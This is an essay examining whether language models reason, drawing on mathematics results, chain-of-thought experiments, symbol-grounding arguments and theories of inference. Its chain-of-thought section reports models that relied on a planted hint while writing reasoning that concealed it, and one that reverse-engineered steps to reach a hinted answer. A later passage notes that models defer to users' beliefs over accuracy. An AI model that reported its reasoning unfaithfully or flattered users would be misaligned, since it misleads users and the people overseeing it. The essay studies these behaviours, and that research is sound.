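Another kind of test uses problems with no published answer to recall. Competitions come close because they set new problems every year. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. But olympiad problems always have solutions that their setters know, and may resemble problems from earlier years.

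Research problems are a stricter test. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several areas of mathematics. The AI could have recalled the rediscovered solutions from memory, but it could not have recalled the improved ones in full.

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface, and how quickly this number grows as n increases.

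Some mathematical systems succeed partly because of other software. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs. When a network proposes many steps and Lean rejects the invalid ones, the system can produce a valid proof even if the network often guesses. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean had helped with the unit distance problem, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason.

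He also said that anyone could look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another of its models. Mathematicians can judge a proof without knowing where it came from, but a rewritten summary is poor evidence of how the model found the proof. We also can't tell from one announced success how many other open problems the model failed to solve. The interventions on Claude have the same limitation, since they also showed that something can happen but not how often it does.

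### Whether recombining known steps is reasoning

If a proof is new, the model can't have memorized it, but it may have taken every step from its training data and only combined the steps in a new order. Kambhampati, who accepts the result and says "we are in wondrous times", thinks reasoning models work roughly like this.

The hard part is choosing the steps. If a proof has 20 steps and each could be any of ten familiar moves, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and nearly all of them prove nothing. A model that finds a valid sequence without outside help must have some way to tell which steps fit together. This could be a learned sense of what usually works, but it has to depend on the mathematics of the problem, because no text contains the finished sequence.

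Mathematicians also recombine known steps, and Erdős did so when he first studied the unit distance problem. Take a square grid of 100 × 100 points with neighbouring points one unit apart. It has 2 × 100 × 99 = 19,800 pairs at that distance, since a point inside the grid has only four neighbours. But there are more pairs at some larger distances. For example, 65 is the sum of two squares in two different ways:

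65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²

By Pythagoras's theorem, two points are √65 apart if one is 1 step across and 8 steps up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up. Swapping the numbers and reversing the directions gives 16 such points around any point far enough from the edge. The whole grid has 72,144 pairs at this distance. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes one unit, we have the same number of points but more than three times as many pairs at unit distance as before.

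Larger grids can give a point more partners. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both factors are primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime doubles the number of partners, so 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32. Grids were nothing new in 1946, and in the 17th century Pierre de Fermat had described which primes are sums of two squares. Erdős saw that an old fact about whole numbers answers part of a question about points. We would call this reasoning, and good mathematics, although its parts were familiar.

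Deduction works by applying known rules to given premises, and the symbolic machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn described does only that. So the objection that a model only recombines steps counts against it only if the model combines them without regard to whether they follow from one another. The models that subtracted the small kiwis seem to have done something like this, but it is hard to produce a valid proof of a new result that way.

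Reasoning, under any of the three definitions, requires much less than inventing a new mathematical concept, which most people who reason well never do. A sceptic could still say that the greatest mathematicians do more than recombine existing ideas. Évariste Galois, for instance, studied equations using groups, a concept that hardly existed before him. One proof, however difficult, does not show that a language model could introduce such a concept.

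## Experiments on the reasoning that models write out

A chain of thought resembles the working a person would write out, which can make it seem like evidence of reasoning. If you ask a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm, it may write that 5² + 12² = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. Each step follows from the ones before. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, describes an experiment in which seeing this kind of text made people who couldn't check a model's answers themselves trust them more, whether or not the answers were right.

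But a pupil who has copied "30" from a neighbour can write the same lines above it. We need to know whether the text affects the answer, whether its meaning matters, and whether it accurately describes how the network reached the answer. One can be true without the others. For example, a pupil may need her written sums but not mention that she got the method from her neighbour's paper.

### Whether the text affects the answer

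Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested chains of thought sentence by sentence. They changed each number in a sentence by up to 3, or deleted the sentence if it had no numbers. They then cut the chain off at that point, asked for the final result, and measured how much probability the model still gave to its original answer. They did this once with the earlier sentences intact and once with the numbers in those sentences changed too, since a sentence may seem useless only because the earlier text already contains the same information. The score for a sentence is

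T = ½ (|p − p′| + |q − q′|)

Here p is the probability of the original answer with the sentence intact, and p′ is the probability with it altered. Similarly, q and q′ are these probabilities when the earlier sentences contain wrong numbers. Suppose p = 0.90, p′ = 0.89, q = 0.50 and q′ = 0.20. The score is then ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155, and nearly all of it comes from the drop between q and q′, so the sentence matters mainly when the earlier sentences contain wrong numbers.

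On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, altering many of the sentences changed the probability by an average of at most half a percentage point (a score of 0.005 or less). The share of such sentences was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these sentences were checks. In one example, altering a check made almost no difference. The model had already calculated that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches, and when it wrote that it would compute this more accurately, it got 4.14 again.

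Other sentences mattered a great deal. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the sentences and gave the model the shortened chain, it kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences instead. They also trained a smaller model on 300 shortened chains. It then used an average of 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

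The scores probably understate how much early steps matter, because the researchers ask for the answer right after the altered sentence and so measure only its immediate effect. In the triangle problem, changing 169 might have little effect on the probability of "30" while the model is still far from an answer, though it would greatly affect the next line. Deleting sentences doesn't solve this problem, because a later line such as "the third side is 13" may still contain the result. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

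They also found that whether a model uses a written step depends partly on the model's activations. They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation for low-scoring sentences from the average for high-scoring ones. They then took problems that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly despite an error they had inserted into one step. Adding the vector to the activations for that step made the answer wrong in 55% of cases, as if the model now relied on the error. Adding a random vector of the same length made it wrong in 4%. In other cases, a model had written a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on earlier errors. Adding the vector to the activations for the check corrected up to about 51% of these answers.

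### Whether the meaning of the text matters

The text a model writes before its answer can affect that answer even if the text's meaning plays no part. This is hard to test in large models, whose chains of thought may run for pages in ambiguous English. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on a task where a program can check every step. Each network received a description of a maze on a 30 × 30 grid and had to write a path from start to goal.

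The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. It gives each cell it reaches a score

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A cell four moves from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, scores 4 + 7 = 11. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest score. The researchers turned its search into a written trace that lists each cell as A* finds it and again when A* has dealt with it. One network learned from 500,000 examples, each with a maze, the trace of the search and a correct path.

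The researchers trained a second network on the same mazes and paths, but swapped each maze's trace for that of another maze. When tested, both networks wrote their own trace before the path. On 1,000 mazes of the kind used in training, the network trained on correct traces found a valid path in 79.9% of cases, the one trained on swapped traces in 83.3%, and one trained without traces in 10.0%. None of the second network's traces were valid searches of the maze it was given. The researchers also trained networks on grids with randomly scattered walls and tested them on cave-like grids. There, training on swapped traces led to much better results than training on correct ones (95.4% against 62.1%).

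Writing a trace therefore helped enormously even when it had nothing to do with the maze. But the researchers swapped the traces in the training data, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to benefit from irrelevant steps. A network trained on relevant steps may still use what they mean, and another result suggests that it does. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. If the connection between trace and maze made no difference, a few swapped traces should have done no harm. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude instead that the traces have to be consistent rather than correct.

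Rewarding correct paths did not reliably make the traces more accurate. For the network trained on correct traces from grids with scattered walls, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on such grids from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the original mazes, this share stayed at around 98%.

The second network's success is a problem both for the view that the reasoning happens in the text and for the view that the network only produces plausible text. The original mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads from start to goal, and a trace about a different maze doesn't contain that route. The network has to work out the route in its activations, unless its traces carry information in a form that the checking program can't detect.

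Meaningless text can also help models solve problems. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman replaced the chain of thought with filler such as a row of dots. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that models with filler solved problems they had failed to solve without it, particularly after training with dense supervision, which gives a network detailed feedback instead of only marking its final answer.

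Dots can help because a transformer computes activations at every position, so a longer text lets it do more computation in parallel. But the theorem on ceilings still applies, so dots shouldn't help with a long series of steps that each depend on the last. Since the models needed special training to use the dots well, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary chains of thought work the same way.

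### Whether the text reports the computation

Even if a model needs its written steps, they may leave out what decided the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding a hint such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that the models usually chose the suggested answer, though they would often have picked another one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, the models wrote as if other considerations had led to the answer.

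These rates depend on the test. In an experiment by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model from the same company, did so 7% of the time. Training for reasoning may therefore make a model's written reasoning more informative. Zaman and Srivastava also warn that hint tests can overstate the problem, because a chain of thought that omits the hint may still accurately report other steps that the model used.

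Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the result to 4. An analysis of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. This is bad mathematics, but the model did compute an intermediate value and use it.

Sometimes a model gets the right answer despite an error in its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then adds up the sides using the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have obtained 13 some other way, by calculating it or by remembering a common textbook triangle.

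Barez and colleagues argue that such mismatches are likely to persist because a transformer computes many things in parallel, whereas text can only present one step after another. To find the square root of 144, a model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and also use a more general method. The written explanation will probably mention only one of these, and if someone deletes it from the text, the other method can still produce 12. This complicates experiments like the one by Zhao and colleagues, since altering a step may make no difference even when the step describes a method the model used.

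They don't require a chain of thought to describe every computation. To count as an explanation, in their view, it must include all the important causes of the answer, and the answer must depend on its steps. They also want the steps to meet normal standards of good reasoning, though they concede that a faithful account of bad reasoning would fail this last requirement.

### Whether unreliable text counts against reasoning

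Kambhampati and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop calling these texts reasoning or thinking. DeepSeek-R1 became known for writing "aha" in the middle of a solution, which its developers took as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no internal state that could change suddenly, and that writing "aha" only adds one more token to the text it processes in the next step.

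This claim seems too strong. The word "aha" alone is indeed no evidence of insight, since many people write it in the training texts. But something in the network's activations made the word probable at that point. It might be a learned tendency to imitate such texts or a representation of an error in the previous line. We can find out only by examining the activations.

They suggest that the intermediate text may work as an addition to the prompt, one that the model has learned to write because it makes success more likely:

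P(correct | task + added text) > P(correct | task)

The added text would not need to make sense to people. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that it may be like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The inequality would also hold if the added text were a valid derivation that the model followed line by line, so we can't use it to determine whether the text prompts recall or carries intermediate results. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative. They limit their main claim to whether users can interpret the text, and exclude research on how it helps the model.

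The effect isn't limited to networks trained from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe experiments that fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, where incorrect steps paired with correct answers worked better than correct steps. Small networks trained on mazes may still tell us little about large commercial models. Outsiders can't easily check because, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought.

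These results don't rule out that models sometimes compute through the steps they write, as the small transformers did in He and colleagues' version of the cup problem. Zhao and colleagues' deletion of high-scoring sentences suggests that a large model also does this on real mathematics problems. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the alternative view that on hard tasks the text may be part of the computation, and that we should therefore judge its faithfulness task by task. One would most expect decorative steps on easy problems, which a model could solve without writing anything.

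People also misreport how they reach conclusions. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations for their decisions. A shopper might list a product's advantages when something she never noticed in her surroundings had swayed her. In some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, the hemisphere that controls speech explains actions that the other one started, without access to the real cause.

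Barez and colleagues still think it reasonable to hold models' explanations to a higher standard than people's. In important matters, we can check what people say against documents and other evidence, but developers often use chains of thought without such checks. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, whereas they may not inspect people's thoughts at will. These are good reasons not to rely on a model's explanation, but they don't bear on whether the model reasoned, just as the shopper's mistake doesn't show that she can't reason.

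Nisbett and Wilson studied how people explain their decisions after making them, so the comparison fits Claude's description of how it had added 36 and 59. It fits a chain of thought less well, because a chain of thought comes before the answer and is more like the notes someone makes while working on a problem. Such notes can be useful even if they leave out some of the writer's thinking and include lines that turn out not to matter.

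An unfaithful chain of thought is therefore a good reason not to read the text as a record of what the network did. It also weakens any argument that a model must reason because it writes convincing steps, but it leaves open whether the network reasons internally.

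## Whether reasoning requires knowing what words mean

Someone could accept every experimental result about language models and still deny that they reason. On this view, it makes no difference what the network computes, because the network doesn't know what any of its words are about. The argument has three premises:

1. Reasoning is about something, so a reasoner's words or thoughts must mean something to the reasoner.
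2. Words learned only from other words mean nothing to the learner.
3. A language model learns its words only from other words.

If all three are true, a language model does not reason. But the phrase "mean something to" is ambiguous. It could require only that the model's internal states refer to things in the world, as a map of Paris refers to Paris without understanding anything. Or it could require that the model understand what those states refer to. Most replies to the second premise show at most that models meet the weaker requirement.

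### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The best-known thought experiment on this subject is the Chinese Room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching one batch of symbols with another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that a native speaker might have written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares the symbols to a computer's database and the rules to its program. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce intentionality, the property of being about something, and that anything that does produce it must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.

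This argument doesn't depend on how a program was made, so it applies equally to a network trained on photographs and to a theorem prover with hand-written rules of logic. If it succeeds, it succeeds against every program, and it makes no difference that language models learn relationships between words.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how symbols could mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese characters, so a learner who knows none of them never gets to the things they stand for. His solution is to connect some symbols to what the senses detect. In a later blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) estimates that around 1,000 words need such a connection. Definitions can supply the rest. For instance, someone who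 can recognise a cup and a handle can learn "mug" from a description.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020 with a story that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never seen a coconut on land or heard anyone say the word, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

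Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed when a castaway asked for something like instructions for building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never notice the octopus. The thought experiment then loses a testable prediction and rests only on the intuition that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own.

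A year later, Bender and other colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that produce fluent text by recombining linguistic forms. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes their point to be that such recombination may have no connection to meaning. He also reports that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. On this definition, the octopus and the man in the room lack different things. A robot that learned to pick and sort coconuts might meet Harnad's requirement, but it would not meet Searle's if a program controlled it. It might also still have no intention to communicate.

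### The systems reply

Many people respond to the Chinese Room by saying that the man is only one part of a system that also contains the symbols and the rules, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Likewise, nobody claims that a single layer of a language model understands anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replies that the man could memorise the entire system. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

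A defender of the systems reply can say that memorising the rules gives one person two separate sets of abilities. If you ask the man in English what the Chinese word for "rain" means, he says he has no idea. If you ask him in Chinese, he works through the rules and produces a correct explanation. Searle treats the English answer as the one that counts, which is the point in dispute. The reply therefore blocks the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", but it gives no reason to think that the system does understand.

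### Meaning as a word's role in inference

One can also reject the second premise by arguing that meaning consists largely of relations between words. According to conceptual-role theories, a word's meaning is its role in thought, including the inferences it supports. Someone who has learned "and" can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and can join two statements she accepts into one. There seems to be nothing more to know about the word. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models may capture important parts of meaning in this way, even if their words don't refer to anything.

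Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of relations are internally consistent, so something other than consistency has to determine which one describes our world. For example, texts say that most people write with their right hand and that the heart sits slightly to the left. But a reader who had never seen a body could not work out from these sentences which side is which, because every relation between the words "left" and "right" and other words would stay the same if the two swapped meanings.

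Text does convey a lot of this structure. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numbers computers use for them, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and it then did well at giving the numbers for other colour words. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard found that a linear formula can translate between the vectors of models trained only on text and those of models trained only on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who describe both studies, don't consider such matches sufficient for reference, because some mapping always exists between two sets of things.

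They make an exception for logical words such as "and" and "or", whose relations to other words fully capture their meaning, and they think the same may hold for "therefore". A model could then learn the full meaning of "and" without knowing what rain is. This is a large exception in a dispute about reasoning, because whether a conclusion follows in propositional logic depends only on words of this kind.

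### Reference inherited from other speakers

People refer to many things they have never encountered. Almost everyone who talks about Napoleon learned the name from other people's words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the same applies to language models. As Rhee explains their view, the words in the texts the models learn from have a history of use that connects them to things. Koch extended this idea in 2025, building on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory that a name keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker. "Napoleon" in a model's output would then refer to Napoleon for the same reason it does when we say it.

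One difficulty is that Kripke expected each new speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Another is that this kind of reference requires very little. A photocopy of a biography contains words that refer to Napoleon, but the photocopier isn't thinking about him. Rhee similarly objects that a history of use does not explain how a model uses the reference it inherits. He tries to explain this by what the model can do with a word, such as distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and by the numerical relations that training derives from text. He concludes that models may have a "derivative" form of reference, but denies that they understand.

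Harnad replies to a correspondent who compared language models to blind people, who know a great deal about colours from what others tell them. He accepts that much of language works this way. But blind people can understand these descriptions because they have connected enough other words to their own experience. A model trained only on text has no such connections, and in his view words can't all get their meaning from other words.

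### Internal states selected by feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model can refer to things without any experience of its own. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for this. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first. It carries information about fire, but it has no function, so it can't misrepresent anything. An animal's edge-detecting visual neurons meet both, because evolution favoured them for detecting edges. They misrepresent the scene if they respond when there is no edge.

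Text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world. The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, a model succeeds by predicting the next token, whatever the facts are. But in later training on human judgments, raters are often told to prefer truthful answers. If a rater asks how many moons Mars has, an internal state that leads the model to answer "two" survives this training partly because Mars has two moons. If the model later answers "three", it is wrong about Mars, and not just about which word usually comes next.

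This argument has a gap, because raters reward answers they believe. If most of them thought that Mars had three moons, training would favour "three". One could therefore say that the model's states have the function of tracking the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can often be wrong and still keep its content, as when a prey animal reacts to predators that aren't there. But this doesn't settle whether the content is about Mars or about the raters' opinions, since these two interpretations differ only when the raters are mistaken.

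In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière also tentatively suggest that text prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move. A reader of the post objected that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated causal chain wouldn't change that. This is a good objection to the claim that such a model understands, but the two philosophers don't make that claim. If their account is right, it refutes the second premise only if "mean something to" requires no more than reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that reference is the relevant relation, but considers the problem unsolved.

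### Images, robots and the system around the model

The third premise is false of the many current models that also learn from images and sound, though it is less clear how much this helps. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of recordings from millions of people. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would have only recordings made by people, just as a language model has only their texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that learning from other senses is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

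Robots are a better case because their training can depend on what happens when they act. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and models from Physical Intelligence, which learn from images, language, body positions and movements together. Some of their internal states persist because they help the robot succeed. Harnad also thinks a language model would have a chance of meaning what it said if it were an autonomous robot that could recognise and handle the things its words name.

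The computer scientist Murray Shanahan distinguishes a bare language model from the system around it. A bare model that completes "The country south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi" has supplied a likely continuation, which it has no way to check. An encyclopaedia contains the same fact, but we don't say that it believes it. Shanahan thinks that talk of beliefs becomes more appropriate as the system gains parts such as a camera, a robot arm or software tools. If so, the argument would apply to the bare model but not necessarily to the systems people use. A camera helps more than a search engine, because it can show that a sentence is false, while a search engine mostly gives the model more text.

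### Deriving a conclusion from meaningless symbols

The first premise can be tested with a pencil. Suppose someone gives you this rule: whenever you have "x @ y" and "x", you may write "y". You then receive three lines:

K @ M

M @ T

K

From the first and third lines you write M, and from M and the second line you write T. If @ means "if … then", your derivation is valid for any three statements we put in place of the letters. You also needed M as an intermediate result. So you have met the behavioural and computational definitions of reasoning, at least for this rule, without knowing what the letters or the @ sign stand for.

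Harnad himself writes that nobody needs to understand symbols to carry out an algorithm on them. He takes this as a reason to think that computation can't produce meaning. But it also implies that people can reach valid conclusions without knowing what the symbols mean, so a defender of the first premise must be using "reasoning" in the agential sense. In that sense, you were only calculating, because you didn't know that K and "K @ M" stated anything and so didn't take them to support M.

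Now suppose someone tells you that @ means "if … then", but not what the letters stand for. You write the same lines, but you can see why each one follows, and most people would call this reasoning. You only had to learn the meaning of a logical word, and relations between words may be able to supply that kind of meaning. A defender of the premise could answer that nobody understands "if … then" without already understanding some statements that can be true or false, and that this takes contact with the world. That is plausible as an account of how people learn "if … then", but showing that there is no other way to learn it would take a further argument.

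Most everyday reasoning isn't formal, however. The conclusion that a vase probably broke when it fell on a stone floor depends on what vases and stone are like. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models draw reasonable conclusions of this kind across many subjects, and that no AI system without extensive training on language does so. He attributes this to how much detail language leaves out. Half a minute of low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as the full text of *War and Peace*. A description keeps mainly the facts people care about, so a system has far fewer possible continuations to consider. If he is right, learning from words made general inference feasible for these systems. His evidence concerns behaviour, though, so it can't persuade someone who thinks that reasoning requires understanding.

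Learning only from text can still leave gaps. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". A person looking at the bag can see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 often answered as though the label would mislead her. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the problem stated what follows from the bag being transparent. In those cases the models could correctly infer what the person believed, but they had not supplied a fact about seeing that people rarely need to write down.

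## Whether such computation counts as reasoning

People who deny that a language model reasons often say that it is only doing statistics, or that it is "autocomplete on steroids". In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply that doing statistics doesn't mean a model is only doing statistics. For example, Michael Jordan isn't only a basketball player just because he is one, and a hundred-dollar bill is worth a hundred dollars even though it consists of dyed linen and cotton.

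### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr explained in his book *Vision* (1982) how several descriptions of one system can all be correct. A cash register, for example, can be described at three levels. The top level is what it does, which is add up prices. The middle level is how it does this, perhaps by adding each column of digits and carrying the ones. The bottom level is the gears or transistors that carry out these steps. The machine adds even though a list of its transistors doesn't mention addition.

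Saying that a language model predicts the next token describes it at the top level, and saying that it multiplies large tables of numbers describes it at the bottom level. Reasoning in the computational sense concerns the middle level, the steps by which the model gets from a question to an answer, so both statements can be true of a model that reasons. If such descriptions ruled out reasoning, they would rule it out in people too. A nerve cell collects signals from other cells and fires when they are strong enough, and we can describe this without mentioning premises or conclusions.

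A sceptic might add that the statistical description explains everything a model does, leaving nothing for reasoning to explain. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has produced such an explanation, and that the sceptic begs the question by assuming that a model's understanding is not among the things to be explained. The sceptic could avoid the second objection by trying to explain only which tokens the model writes. But even a complete explanation of the tokens would leave open whether the model reasons, since a calculator adds even though its electronics fully explain which digits light up.

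"Only statistics" can also be a claim about the middle level. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a view on which a model only counts word sequences, such as how often "dog" rather than "cat" follows "The best pet is a". A model that did only this would not reason in the computational sense. The experiment in which replacing Texas with California changed the model's output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is evidence against this view.

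The comparison with nerve cells rebuts a bad argument against reasoning in language models, but it gives us no reason to think that they do reason. A weather program calculates the air pressure at noon and uses the result to calculate the wind at one o'clock, but few people would say that it reasons. It produces intermediate results, whereas the computational definition of reasoning requires intermediate conclusions. A better sceptical argument is therefore that many computations are not reasoning, so anyone who says a model reasons has to explain what makes one of its internal states a conclusion.

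### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaviour alone does not settle whether a machine is intelligent. He imagined a machine in which programmers had stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour, so that it only has to look up the next line. Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

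If he is right, two systems can give exactly the same answers even though only one of them reasons, so findings about a network's internal workings can help show whether it reasons.

Rothschild argues that even a language model that repeated passages from its training data would have to work out which passage answers the question, which is a difficult inference. He allows one exception, when the prompt and the answer appear together in the training data as a single sequence. Block's machine relies on such stored sequences for every conversation. A language model can't do this in general, because there are far too many possible texts, but it may well do so for a familiar riddle.

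Cappelen and Dever don't think such thought experiments weaken their case. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Likewise, they say, a good answer is strong evidence of a mind even if a mindless system could have given it. This argument works against Block's machine, which doesn't exist, but it works less well against memorisation. Language models do memorise, so we would want to know more about how a model produced a good answer before treating it as strong evidence of a mind.

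### What makes a step an inference

Philosophers disagree about what makes a mental step an inference, so the same computation counts as inference on some accounts but not on others. One example is the model that gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, where the premises are that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

One thought can cause another without any inference. Seeing rain may remind you of a holiday in Wales, but you don't conclude anything about Wales from the rain. Boghossian's 2014 taking condition excludes such cases because it requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) notes that he also connects this condition with responsibility, because taking is something we do, and people can hold us responsible for doing it badly.

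To meet this condition, the model would need a state for Texas that leads to a state for Austin, and it would also have to treat the first as a reason for the second. The Dallas experiment showed that the first state influences the second, but it did not test whether the model treats the first as a reason.

It is hard to say what researchers should look for. If taking were an extra belief, such as "these facts about Texas support the answer Austin", the thinker would need a further inference to apply it, and that inference would need its own taking. A dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows a similar regress. A tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true, but the tortoise still asks why he should accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs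 another premise, and so on without end.

At some point, then, a thinker has to move from premises to conclusion without consulting another belief. Boghossian explains this move as following a rule, and suggests we may be unable to analyse rule-following any further. This stops the regress but leaves us no definite test of whether a network or a brain is reasoning.

The philosopher John Broome gives a fuller account, in which you follow a rule in reasoning if you are disposed to move from certain contents to others and the move seems right to you. Its seeming right involves being open to correction, so that you might change your mind after checking. To meet the first condition, the model must also get from Oakland to Sacramento and from Miami to Tallahassee. To meet the second, it must be disposed to withdraw a wrong answer because the answer is wrong. Models often withdraw answers when users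 correct them, but Floridi and colleagues point out that they also tend to favour what users believe over what is accurate. If a model gives up the correct answer "Austin" as readily as it gives up a mistake, it is responding to the user's disagreement rather than to an error.

Other philosophers drop the taking condition. Crispin Wright proposed that you infer a conclusion when you accept it for the reason that you accept the premises. You don't also have to judge that the premises support it. Susanna Siegel describes a customer in a post office queue who comes to think that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone, expression and manner, but couldn't say which of these led to the thought. Siegel counts this as inference. On such accounts, the model's answer has to depend in the right way on its states for the premises, and the swap from Texas to California is good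 evidence that it does. The remaining question is whether the model accepts that Dallas is in Texas, or only contains a state that carries the information.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum take a similar view. According to *How LLMs Might Think*, they restrict explicit taking to "rich" inferences and recognise a more basic kind, which need not be slow or reflective. In basic inference, a rule guides the step directly, without the thinker having any attitude towards the rule. This differs from association, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. An association between Texas and Austin would tend to produce "Austin" whatever the question was. If the same internal representation of Texas leads to "Austin" when the question is about capitals and to something else when it is about neighbouring states, the step looks more like the application of a rule. Swapping France for China in Claude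 changed its answers about capital, language and continent, which is some evidence of this.

According to functionalists, a state is a belief or a conclusion because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes together with other states. Researchers looking for a concept of Texas would therefore look for a state that Dallas, Houston and a description of the Alamo all activate, and that affects answers on many subjects. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge. Such a feature plays part of the role of a concept, but how much of that role it needs to play is a further question, since a person's belief that Dallas is in Texas can also affect which flight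 she books.

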